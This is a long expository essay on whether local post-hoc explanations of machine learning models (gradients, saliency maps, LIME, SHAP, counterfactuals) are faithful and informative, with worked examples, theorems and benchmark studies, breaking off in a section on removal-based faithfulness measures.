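# Whether Local Explanations of AI Models Are Useful When They Can Mislead

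## What a local explanation says about a prediction

Explainable AI is the part of machine learning research that tries to tell people why a model produced a given output. Much of this research deals with *local explanations*, which are accounts of why a model gave one particular output for one particular input, such as why a loan applicant received a certain score or why an image classifier labelled a photograph a Siberian husky. LIME, SHAP and saliency maps are the best-known methods for producing local explanations, and people use them widely. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) counted more than 21,000 papers that had cited the original LIME article by January 2025. All three methods can also mislead, sometimes badly.

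A model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_d$, and returns a score $f(x)$. The numbers are called *features*, and they might represent the columns of a loan application, the pixels of a photograph, or which words occur in a text. The score might be a probability of default, or how strongly the input supports the label "husky". Training fixes the function, and afterwards anyone with access can run it on any input and see the score. But $f$ may involve millions of arithmetic steps, and nobody can tell from reading them why it returned a particular score.

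*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) describes explanation methods as statistics of functions. The mean summarizes a large dataset in one number. Similarly, an explanation method takes a large function, one input and usually some data, and returns a short list of numbers as a summary. As with any summary, someone can compute it correctly without knowing which questions it answers.

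A *global* explanation summarises the model's behaviour over all inputs, for instance with a plot of how the average score changes as income rises. A feature's local and global importance can differ. A record of bankruptcy may hardly matter across a million applicants, because few have one, but still decide the outcome for an applicant who does.

LIME, SHAP and saliency maps are also *post-hoc*, meaning that a separate procedure computes the explanation after training. The alternative is an *interpretable model*, which is simple enough that people can follow its calculation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors to predict whether somebody will be arrested again. Rudin reports that a model of three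 if-then rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts equally well. People can see how that model reaches a prediction by reading its rules, so it needs no separate explanation. She argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself, and that people should stop using such explanations for high-stakes decisions.

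A claim that a model is interpretable by design also needs to be verified, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Their example is attention, the weights many language models use to combine information from different words. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later studies cast doubt on that.

### The gradient, LIME and the Shapley value

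Most of what follows is about three calculations. Each produces a *feature attribution*, which scores every part of the input by its influence on the output.

The gradient is the simplest:

$$w_i = \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x}$$

Here $x_i$ is feature $i$, and the bar means we take the derivative at $x$, the input being explained. The number $w_i$ is a slope, so if feature $i$ rises by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ and the other features stay fixed, the score changes by about $w_i\varepsilon$. The gradient does not measure the effect of large changes. For small changes to several features at once, it gives only the sum of their separate effects.

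Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this to image classifiers. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, and the size of a pixel's weight shows how much it matters. A deep network is far from linear, so they used the gradient to build a linear approximation of it near the image of interest. A single backward pass gives the slope for every pixel. They then took the absolute value (for colour images, the largest across the colour channels) and drew the result as a heatmap, called a *saliency map*. Bright pixels are those where a small change would move the score a lot. The map does not show whether the score would rise or fall, because the absolute value drops the sign.

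Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and tested this by using the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition. With five guesses per image, the method failed on 46.4% of the test set, compared with 29.9% for the winner. But the winner had trained for the task, while the network behind the maps had been trained only on image labels. So the maps do contain information about where objects are, but they don't show what the network does with the pixels they highlight. Rudin shows two heatmaps of the same photograph, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same.

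LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, and it never looks inside the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start by cutting the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words, or patches of similar pixels. The procedure makes many altered copies of the input with some parts missing, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, in which copies close to the original count for more. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

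$$\sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$z'$ is a string of ones and zeros that shows which parts of the original a copy keeps, and $z$ is the copy in the form the complex model takes as input. $f(z)$ is the complex model's score for the copy, and $g(z')$ is the simple model's estimate of that score. $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the copy and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight $\pi_x$ falls with distance. $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complexity, such as a cap on the number of words in the explanation.

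The output is one coefficient per part. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model diagnoses a patient with flu, and "sneeze" and "headache" get positive coefficients while "no fatigue" gets a negative one. A coefficient is roughly how much keeping that part adds to the score across altered copies near the input, assuming that the parts contribute independently. That assumption can be wrong, and Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear fit. They add that the choice of parts can rule out the true reason in advance. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no list of present and absent patches will show that. As a partial remedy, they propose measuring how well the simple model fits the sampled copies and showing the user that figure as well.

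The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way of dividing a joint payoff among players. For explanation, the features are the players and the payoff is the model's score:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, $S$ runs over every group of features that leaves out feature $i$, and $|S|$ is the size of the group. $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are "present". The square bracket is the change in score when feature $i$ joins the group. If the features arrive one by one in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the average change in the score when feature $i$ arrives, over all possible orders.

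Shapley proved that this is the only division with four properties. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes anything gets zero, and when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two games. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) note in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that game theorists have doubts about the last property.

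One thing remains open: what it means for a feature to be absent. A model generally cannot run with a blank where income should be. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the source of the name SHAP, let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output given the features in $S$, in other words its average score over cases that share those values. The SHAP values then lead step by step from the average prediction to the actual one:

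$$f(x)=\phi_0+\phi_1+\dots+\phi_d$$

where $\phi_0$ is the average prediction. A simpler option is to pick one *reference input*, also called the baseline, and give every absent feature its value from there. Either way $\phi_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the gap between this prediction and some comparison.

For a linear model with independent features, $\phi_i$ is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average, which is roughly what most people would want. Lundberg and Lee also proved that LIME's regression returns exact Shapley values under one particular choice of weights and no complexity penalty, so the two methods are more closely related than they look. The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation. With 20 features there are over a million groups to evaluate, so software usually samples them or uses shortcuts.

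### A lender with two requirements

Suppose a lender approves only those applicants who meet two requirements, say a sufficient income and a clean repayment record. Let $a=1$ if the applicant meets the income requirement and $a=0$ if not, and let $b$ do the same for the repayment record. The model is

$$f(a,b)=ab$$

where a score of 1 means approval and 0 means refusal. An applicant fails both requirements, so $a=b=0$ and the lender refuses. Why?

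Take as reference input an applicant who meets both requirements, $(1,1)$. To compute the Shapley values one needs the score for every mixture of the two people:

| Features set to the applicant's values | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| neither | (1, 1) | 1 |
| income only | (0, 1) | 0 |
| repayment record only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| both | (0, 0) | 0 |

There are two orders of arrival. If income arrives first, it takes the score from 1 to 0, a change of −1, and the repayment record then changes nothing. If the repayment record arrives first, it takes the −1 and income changes nothing. Averaged over the two orders,

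$$\phi_a=\tfrac12(0-1)+\tfrac12(0-0)=-\tfrac12$$

and by symmetry $\phi_b=-\tfrac12$. The two shares add up to −1, which is exactly the gap between this applicant and the reference.

The gradient of $f$ has two components: the slope in $a$, $\partial f/\partial a=b$, and the slope in $b$, $\partial f/\partial b=a$. Both are zero at $(0,0)$.

The applicant probably cares most about what would happen after correcting one of the problems. Correcting income alone gives $f(1,0)=0$ and correcting the repayment record alone gives $f(0,1)=0$, so neither changes the prediction. Correcting both raises it by 1.

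LIME's coefficients depend on how it samples and weights inputs. If it sets each feature to either the applicant's value or the reference value, it produces the same four inputs as in the table. When all four count equally, the best-fitting weighted sum has a coefficient of −1/2 for each feature, the same as the Shapley values. This sum fits the model poorly, giving a score of 1/4 to an applicant who has corrected one problem, where the model gives 0. A narrower weighting shrinks both coefficients towards zero.

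These calculations are all correct, but an applicant who receives the Shapley values in a letter will be inclined to conclude, wrongly, that each problem accounts for half of the refusal and that fixing one would get them halfway to approval. Fixing only one would still leave them refused. The −1/2 for income is the average of two comparisons, and one of those concerns a different person, someone with a perfect repayment record, for whom income would decide the outcome.

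Kumar and colleagues argue more generally that the effect of changing one feature is only one of many contributions averaged into a Shapley value, and nothing guarantees that the average resembles it. The problem can arise even without interactions between features. Their example is a model with a single feature, $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, in a population where $x$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average score is 0. A person at $x=1$ has the maximum score of 2, so the Shapley value of $x$ is +2. Because this person is already above average, the natural advice is to raise $x$ further, but any change from $x=1$ lowers the score.

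The problem in the lender example gets worse with more requirements. If there are five and an applicant fails them all, each feature gets −1/5, and correcting four of them still doesn't change the decision. Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for any model that multiplies its features together. If the features are independent and average zero, they all receive equal credit, even when one value is far larger than the rest.

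People can misread the gradient in a different way. Someone who takes a zero gradient to mean that a feature is irrelevant would conclude that neither income nor repayment record matters to the model, even though those are the only two features it uses. Bordt and colleagues list this misreading among the errors that researchers have documented.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through nearly the same example, the product of two features with the roles of applicant and reference reversed, and do not think it a problem that correct answers differ. On their view, each number is the answer to its own comparison question, and the comparison should be reported with it. Bordt and colleagues argue that if methods all meant to show "which features are important" disagree this much, they cannot all be formalising the same idea, and the connection between the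 numbers and the question is unclear. The lender example partly supports both views. The −1/2 has an exact meaning, given by the formula, but it is hard to think of a question that a refused applicant would naturally ask to which −1/2 is the answer. If the applicant asked what would have to change for the lender to approve them, the answer would be both features, and an attribution is the wrong tool for finding that out.

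### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers judge explanations by two standards that are easy to confuse. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. *Plausibility* is how convincing it looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg urged the field to keep the two apart. They describe a system in which a second program learns from human-written examples to compose a reason for each of the model's decisions. The reasons will read well because the program was trained to make them read well, but nothing ensures that they reflect the model's calculation.

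An explanation can match a model's outputs without being faithful to how the model produced them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts re-arrest using only age and criminal history. Both features correlate with race in the data, so a rule based on race could reproduce many of the predictions. The explanation "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" would then fit the outputs fairly well, even though the model doesn't use race.

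In Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case, a judge sees such a risk score with a plausible but unfaithful explanation and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They observe that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation.

They also invent a case in which an unfaithful explanation is useful. A heatmap highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. The highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works, but users would still make better decisions with it, since they would trust the sensible-looking maps and distrust the silly ones. An experiment in which explanations improve people's decisions therefore does not show that the explanations are faithful.

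The lender example shows why faithfulness is hard to apply as a yes-or-no test. The Shapley values correctly show that the two failures contribute equally and together account for the whole gap, but not that either failure alone is enough for refusal. The gradient shows that the model is flat around the applicant but does not show the approval at $(1,1)$. Jacovi and Goldberg think faithfulness should be graded, because an explanation is by definition an approximation that loses something, and a critic can always find an input where it goes wrong. They ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. Even that is hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which researchers rely on indirect tests with different assumptions and reach conclusions that vary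 across models and tasks.

### Where error enters

An explanation starts as a calculation, passes through the person or organisation that produces it (the *provider*) and ends with the person who reads it and may act on it (the *recipient*). Problems can arise at each stage, and fixing one stage may not fix the others.

The calculation can misrepresent the model. LIME works from randomly altered copies of the input, so two runs on the same input may produce different coefficients. Knab and colleagues list this among several known faults. Common versions of SHAP fill in absent features without regard to the ones present, so they run the model on cases that could not exist. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose third column is always the product of the other two. Changing only the third column makes the model score an input unlike anything in its training data, and its arbitrary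 output goes into the explanation.

The provider chooses the method, the reference input, the neighbourhood from which the copies come and the output to explain, and the recipient seldom sees these choices. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. In the lender's case, the reference $(1,0)$ would have turned both of the −1/2 values into zeros. The provider also chooses how to present the explanation. Rudin complains that researchers tend to show saliency maps only for the correct label, which hides how similar the maps for the wrong labels can be. Providers are not always disinterested, either. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an incentive of whoever does the explaining, and points out that people explain to justify and persuade as well as to teach.

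The recipient can draw a false conclusion from a sound explanation, as the applicant did even though the arithmetic was right and the reference input was reasonable. Bordt and colleagues find this unsurprising given the history of statistics. The *p*-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. Although it has an exact definition and universities have taught it to generations of students, scientists still mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Attributions are newer and more complicated, and people have already read them as evidence that a model is fair or as causes in the world outside the model.

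How much these problems matter depends on whether the recipient can test the explanation. A developer who sees a suspicious heatmap can alter the image and run the model again to check the suspicion. The applicant whose letter gives two values of −1/2 cannot run the model, and may spend a year repairing a repayment record for nothing. What does a local explanation add that justifies these risks, and for whom?

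## How far a local explanation reflects the model

A local explanation can only help somebody understand a model if it tells them something the prediction didn't. Suppose the refused applicant gets a letter saying the reason for the refusal was "your score was 0". That explanation is faithful, since it is true of the model, but it is worthless because it only restates the prediction. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines what it takes for an explanation to be informative and checks several well-known methods against that definition.

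### What an explanation rules out

Before the letter arrives, the applicant may know something about the model, for instance that it is a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions about the features) with at most three levels. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all functions that fit this prior knowledge. The prediction removes every function that would have given the applicant a different score:

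$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F} : g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

Here $x_0$ is the applicant's input and $f$ is the lender's actual model. The explanation, written $\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)$, then removes every function for which the same method would have produced a different explanation:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g,x_0)=\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}$$

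If the two sets are equal, the explanation is *trivial*. Repeating the score is trivial, and so is highlighting the largest number on the application form, because a provider could do that without looking at the model.

Ruling out a few functions is not enough. A decision tree returns the same score throughout each box of inputs and jumps at the edges, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. An applicant who learns that the gradient is zero can rule out only the trees with an edge running exactly through $x_0$. Almost every tree remains, and their scores at other inputs can still be almost anything. Günther and colleagues therefore require the remaining set of functions to be less flexible than the original set, as measured by *Rademacher complexity*.

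This measure comes from learning theory, where it shows how well a set of functions can fit pure noise. Draw $n$ inputs at random and flip a coin for each to label it +1 or −1. Then look for the function in the set whose scores match those labels best, and average the quality of the match over many draws:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F})=\mathbb{E}_{x,\sigma}\;\sup_{g\in\mathcal{F}}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(x_i)$$

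The $\sigma_i$ are the coin flips, and "sup" picks the best-matching function. When scores lie between −1 and 1, a set that can match every pattern of labels has complexity 1. A set with only one function has complexity 0, because a fixed function matches random labels only by luck, and good and bad luck cancel out. An explanation is *informative* if

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}})<R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

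In other words, the explanation has to limit what the model could be doing at other inputs.

For linear models, the gradient reduces the complexity to 0, because the value and slope at one point determine the whole function and leave only one candidate. For the set of all differentiable functions, the gradient doesn't reduce the complexity at all. To prove this, Günther and colleagues take the function that best matches the random labels and bend it in a tiny region around $x_0$ until its slope there agrees with the explanation. None of the random inputs lies in that region, so the function matches the labels as well as before. The same argument works for functions that follow a straight line closely but have tiny, steep wiggles, because the slope at a point then reflects the wiggle and not the line.

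### How far a slope reaches

A limit on how steep the function can be does not solve this problem. What is also needed is a limit on how fast the slope can change. Consider three functions of one feature:

$$f_1(x)=2x,\qquad f_2(x)=2x+2x^2,\qquad f_3(x)=2x-2x^2$$

At $x=0$ all three have the value 0 and the slope 2, so their gradient explanations are identical there. At $x=0.1$ their values are still close, at 0.2, 0.22 and 0.18, but at $x=1$ they are 2, 4 and 0.

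Now suppose somebody knows that the slope changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. This $L$ is a bound on the curvature, and for these three functions $L=4$ is enough. Starting from a slope of 2, the slope after a distance $t$ must lie between $2-4t$ and $2+4t$. Adding up the possible deviation over a step of length $d$ gives

$$\bigl|f(x+d)-f(x)-f'(x)\,d\bigr|\;\le\;\int_0^d L\,t\,dt\;=\;\frac{L\,d^2}{2}$$

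A step of 0.1 therefore changes the output by 0.2 ± 0.02, and a step of 1 changes it by 2 ± 2. The gradient is right to within 10% for the short step, but after the long one the output might not change at all, as happens with $f_3$. In general, a slope $s$ guarantees the direction of the change only for steps shorter than $2|s|/L$. If $L$ is unknown, nobody can tell for what size of step the explanation can be trusted, which is roughly what the negative result for differentiable functions means in practice.

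Other methods follow a similar pattern but use different kinds of simple function. An *anchor* is an if-then rule that describes a region around the input $x_0$, together with its *precision*, the share of inputs in that region with the same predicted label as $x_0$. A *counterfactual* is an alternative input that gets a different label. Günther and colleagues call it *strong* if it is the nearest such input, so that everything closer to $x_0$ keeps the original label, and *weak* if it can be any input with a different label.

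| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions; polynomials of any degree | linear functions; functions with limited slope and curvature |
| SHAP | decision trees of any depth | decision trees of limited depth |
| Anchor, precision below 1 | decision trees of any depth | decision trees of limited depth |
| Anchor, precision 1 | | decision trees of any depth |
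| Weak counterfactual | deep trees; all continuous functions | trees of limited depth |
| Strong counterfactual | | deep trees; all continuous functions |

A gradient depends on a tiny region, so it unsurprisingly reveals little about the rest of the function. The result for SHAP is the least obvious, because SHAP averages the model over large parts of the input space. But the SHAP values at $x_0$ depend only on the model's overall average and on its scores at inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. A tree of unlimited depth can fit any random sample using boxes so small that none contains an input sharing a feature value with $x_0$.

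SHAP fails this test even on additive models, for which it seems ideal. An additive model's score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, and SHAP recovers exactly how much each function contributes at $x_0$ compared with its average. But if those functions can be trees of any depth, the SHAP value for an applicant's income of 30,000 gives exactly what that income contributed but no information about what 31,000 would have contributed.

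One might object that this is all the applicant asked for, since a local explanation is supposed to explain one decision, not to help people reconstruct the model. Günther and colleagues reply that every practical method computes its output by probing the model at other inputs, so the explanation necessarily restricts how the model can behave there. They also doubt that anyone could formally judge an explanation method while treating each explanation in isolation. I think the reply works for someone who wants to act on the explanation, because acting means changing the input, but it is less convincing for someone who only wants a correct breakdown of a past score.

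A provider can make an uninformative explanation informative by using a simpler model or by adding a guarantee about a whole region to the explanation. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient becomes informative for functions of limited slope if the provider also guarantees that the gradient changes only slowly within a stated radius of $x_0$. Anchors with a precision of 1 and strong counterfactuals already include such a guarantee, but practical software for counterfactuals searches for some nearby input with a different label, without guaranteeing that it is the nearest. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) extends the negative result by showing that, for continuous functions, a counterfactual remains uninformative even with a guarantee that raising one feature beyond it will never reverse the decision. This guarantee covers only a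 line through the input space, and random inputs practically never fall on that line when there are several features.

### Questions that SHAP values may not answer

Most people who receive an explanation want the answer to a particular question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers two common ones. The first, called *recourse*, is whether raising or lowering a feature, such as income, would improve the score. The second is whether the score reacts at all to a feature that should be irrelevant, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray.

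Their theorems apply to every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction for the reference inputs. It is *linear* if, for a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference input to the case and multiplies that average by the difference between the two. Researchers often cite such properties as a reason to prefer these methods to a plain gradient.

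Completeness caused the problem in Kumar and colleagues' one-feature model, where a Shapley value of +2 made a change that would lower the score look advisable. With a single feature, the attribution $\phi$ must equal the whole gap between this prediction and the reference, and that gap is the same whether the score is rising, flat or falling at the input. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features.

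The full theorem requires some of the reference inputs to lie outside the neighbourhood in question, which is almost always true. The set of possible models must also include functions made of a few straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks of moderate size do. Then, for any behaviour near the input and any number $\phi$, some model behaves that way and receives $\phi$ as its attribution. So a model whose score rises with income can have the same SHAP value for income as one whose score falls with it.

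Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence in the language of medical tests. Suppose a recipient uses some rule to decide from the attribution whether the score is rising or falling. Let the specificity be the probability of a correct answer that the rule can guarantee for every rising model, and the sensitivity the same for every falling model. For every complete and linear method and every rule,

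$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

A coin flip already reaches 0.5 + 0.5. No rule can guarantee to do better than that.

People do use Shapley values to answer such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study in which researchers wanted to know which eligibility criteria they could drop from cancer trials. The researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. That conclusion may be correct, but a value near zero does not establish it.

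A related objection to SHAP comes from computer scientists who derive explanations by formal logic: the method can rank an irrelevant feature above the only relevant one. Suppose a model predicts how many payments an applicant will miss. It predicts 1 for anybody with a guarantor. Without a guarantor, it predicts 4 for people who rent and 0 for people who own their home. All four kinds of applicant are equally common, so the average prediction is 1.5. Consider a homeowner with a guarantor, for whom the model predicts 1. The guarantor settles this prediction, and owning or renting makes no difference to it. The SHAP values are

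$$\phi_{\text{guarantor}}=\tfrac12(1-1.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0,\qquad \phi_{\text{home}}=\tfrac12(0.5-1.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=-\tfrac12$$

If the prediction for renters without a guarantor were 0 instead of 4, SHAP would give the same applicant +1/2 for the guarantor and 0 for the home, even though the effect of changing either feature alone would be the same as before. A logical explanation instead finds a smallest set of features that guarantees the prediction, which here is just the guarantor. That is a better account of what settled the prediction, though finding such sets takes a lot of computation for complex models. The SHAP values correctly divide the gap between 1 and 1.5, but reading them as a ranking of what mattered for this applicant is misleading.

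Both of Bilodeau and colleagues' questions have a more direct solution, which is to run the model. To find out whether the score reacts to a feature, change the feature and see. They calculate how many runs this takes if the score can change by at most $\Lambda$ per unit of the feature. If one looks for a change in the score larger than $\varepsilon$ when the feature moves by up to $\delta$, then $n$ random trials never raise a false alarm and find a real effect with probability at least

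$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{\Lambda\delta}\right)^n$$

With $\Lambda=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five trials are enough for 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that the ten pixels of a small watermark need roughly 20,000 runs for more than 90%. A developer can probably do that many runs on a small model.

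The gradient does better than SHAP in this comparison. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always identifies whether the score is sensitive to a feature, provided that the changes are small enough. This doesn't contradict the finding that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, because how small the changes must be depends on the function's curvature, which can't be determined from the gradient alone.

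### Models that people actually train

All of these theorems are about sets of possible models. One pair of models is enough to break a guarantee that must hold for every model in a set. Training might never produce such a pair, so the theorems alone don't show whether the problem arises in real networks.

Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to think so. The first is a calculation for a family of very simple models, $f(x)=ax^n-x$, where $a$ is drawn from a normal distribution. Even in these models, under mild conditions on the reference inputs, a complete and linear attribution at $x=1$ differs in sign from the slope with probability between a quarter and a half.

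The second is an experiment on eight standard datasets, five of tables (including credit approvals and chess positions) and three of small images. The researchers trained ten networks on each dataset from different random starting points. For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, which gave them the right answers to both questions. They then checked how well those answers could be guessed from the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. On the tables, the plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better. On the images, every method was close to random guessing.

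The results for tables seem more informative to me than those for images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tables were fairly simple, which would explain why slopes were a good guide to their behaviour. If they are right, SHAP failed on simple, well-behaved networks because it measures something other than what the experiment tested, and not because the models were strange ones that exist only in proofs. The image results are harder to interpret because the experiment treated each pixel as a separate feature. People normally look for regions in a heatmap, and a method could highlight the right part of the picture even if it were useless for predicting the effect of one pixel.

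No comparable experiment exists for informativeness as Günther and colleagues define it, and they acknowledge the limits of a purely theoretical approach. Their definition separates informative explanations from uninformative ones but does not measure how informative an explanation is. With a curvature limit of zero, the gradient reveals the whole function; with no limit, it reveals nothing. In between it reveals something, but they cannot say which limits are low enough to be useful. They point out that other researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so the favourable conditions also occur outside toy models. Their analysis leaves out the recipient. Presentation cannot add information that an explanation lacks, and even an informative explanation may be useless to the person who reads it.

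Even so, they conclude that it is hard to imagine local post-hoc explanations in their current form being suitable for audits, regulation and high-risk uses, including those under the European Union's AI Act, unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation stable. How far this conclusion holds depends on what the recipient knows. Developers can measure how quickly the gradient changes around an input, and if it changes slowly, they know more than the theorem assumes. An outside auditor who gets only a list of attributions is much closer to what the theorem assumes.

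Real training adds a further difficulty when features are *collinear*, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Complete here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, which differs from the property in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. If income and monthly rent are almost interchangeable in a dataset, one of two equally accurate models may rely mostly on income and the other mostly on rent. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and rent first for the other, so it changes when the developer retrains. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models. The remaining option is to leave the two features unranked.

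*The Attribution Impossibility* proposes averaging attributions over many trained models as a partial remedy. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of models, but the average no longer ranks features within a collinear group. Averaging helps someone who wants to know what the data support. It is less useful to an applicant whose application went through one particular model, because a faithful explanation has to describe that model, whether or not the explanation is stable.

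### Tests with a known answer

The theorems don't establish how well a method will work on a given network. To find out, researchers have built tests in which they know at least part of the right answer.

Julius Adebayo and others proposed an early set of sanity checks for saliency maps in 2018. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, or trained the network on random labels, and checked whether the maps changed. If a map stays the same when the weights are random, it cannot depend on what the network learned, however well it outlines the object. That makes it a trivial explanation in the sense used above.

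The randomisation test is useful as a first filter, but not much more. A heatmap that displayed the network's weights in scrambled order would pass, because it would change completely when the weights were randomised. A failure can also mislead. Some methods multiply the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, where black has the value 0, such a map is blank outside the digit whatever the weights are. The maps before and after randomisation will both show the shape of the digit and look alike, even though the values within the shape have changed. The result therefore depends partly on the images and on how the researcher measures similarity between maps.

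A more demanding approach is to plant a feature that the model must use and see whether the explanation finds it. It is hard to make sure that the model has to use the planted feature. In an earlier test, researchers gave pictures of dogs and birds backgrounds that matched the label perfectly, and assumed that the right explanation was the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found that a model trained on those pictures could also reach high accuracy from the animals alone. The test had no known right answer to compare explanations with, because the model could have been using either the animal or the background.

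Zhou and colleagues avoided this by removing the original signal. They collected 1,200 photographs of each of eight bird species and paired species that are easy to confuse. They assigned the labels at random, so the birds carried no information about the labels. They then altered the images in one of the two classes by adding a watermark, blur or pixel noise, or by changing the brightness or hue in part of the picture. A model can score highly on this task only by using the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, and for those networks nearly all of the attribution should fall within the altered region.

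None of the five methods tested placed all of its attribution on the altered region. The methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP and GradCAM, which builds its heatmap from a network's internal layers. SHAP did best, placing 69% of its attribution on the altered region on average when that region covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. Results depended heavily on the kind of alteration. The methods were often better at finding a watermark that was present than at showing that the model had relied on the absence of one. SHAP also found large watermarks more easily than small ones, but people need most help with artefacts they would not notice themselves.

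Zhou and colleagues applied the same procedure to text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Because the labels were random, their network could reach its accuracy of over 97% only by using the articles. Yet the articles received just 8.6% of the attention weight, little more than their 7.9% share of the words. *Rationale models* did far better. In these models, one part of the network selects some of the words and another part makes the prediction from those words alone. Almost all of them selected the articles nearly perfectly, but when half of each review contained articles unrelated to the label, some selected those as well.

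High accuracy shows that the planted feature determines the label, but attributions usually describe the score, which the bird could still raise or lower slightly without changing the label. Some attribution outside the altered region may therefore be correct. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 69% and nearly 100%, or why the same method's results varied so much between watermarks and blur. A more serious limitation is that the tests used networks trained on doctored data with no other usable signal. An ordinary model combines many weak signals, and a method could do better or worse on it.

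In these experiments the researchers also knew what to look for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) also planted artefacts in the training data, but they tested whether feature attributions and two other kinds of explanation would reveal a model's reliance on an artefact that the user had no reason to suspect. They concluded that these explanations may be ineffective for this purpose. A faint smudge in one corner of a heatmap may be enough for someone who already suspects that corner, but other users could easily overlook it.

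Zhou and colleagues suggest that, before explaining the real model, developers train one that is certain to rely on a planted feature and do a "dry run" of the explanation method on it. If the method misses a blurred patch in that test, then its failure to identify blurred patches in the real model is weak evidence that the real model doesn't rely on them.

### Removing features and keeping them

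A planted test says nothing directly about the model already in use, for which nobody knows the right answer. Researchers usually fall back on changing the input and watching the score. Two of the most common measures are *comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency*. Let $r$ be the features that an explanation marks as important. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(r)$$

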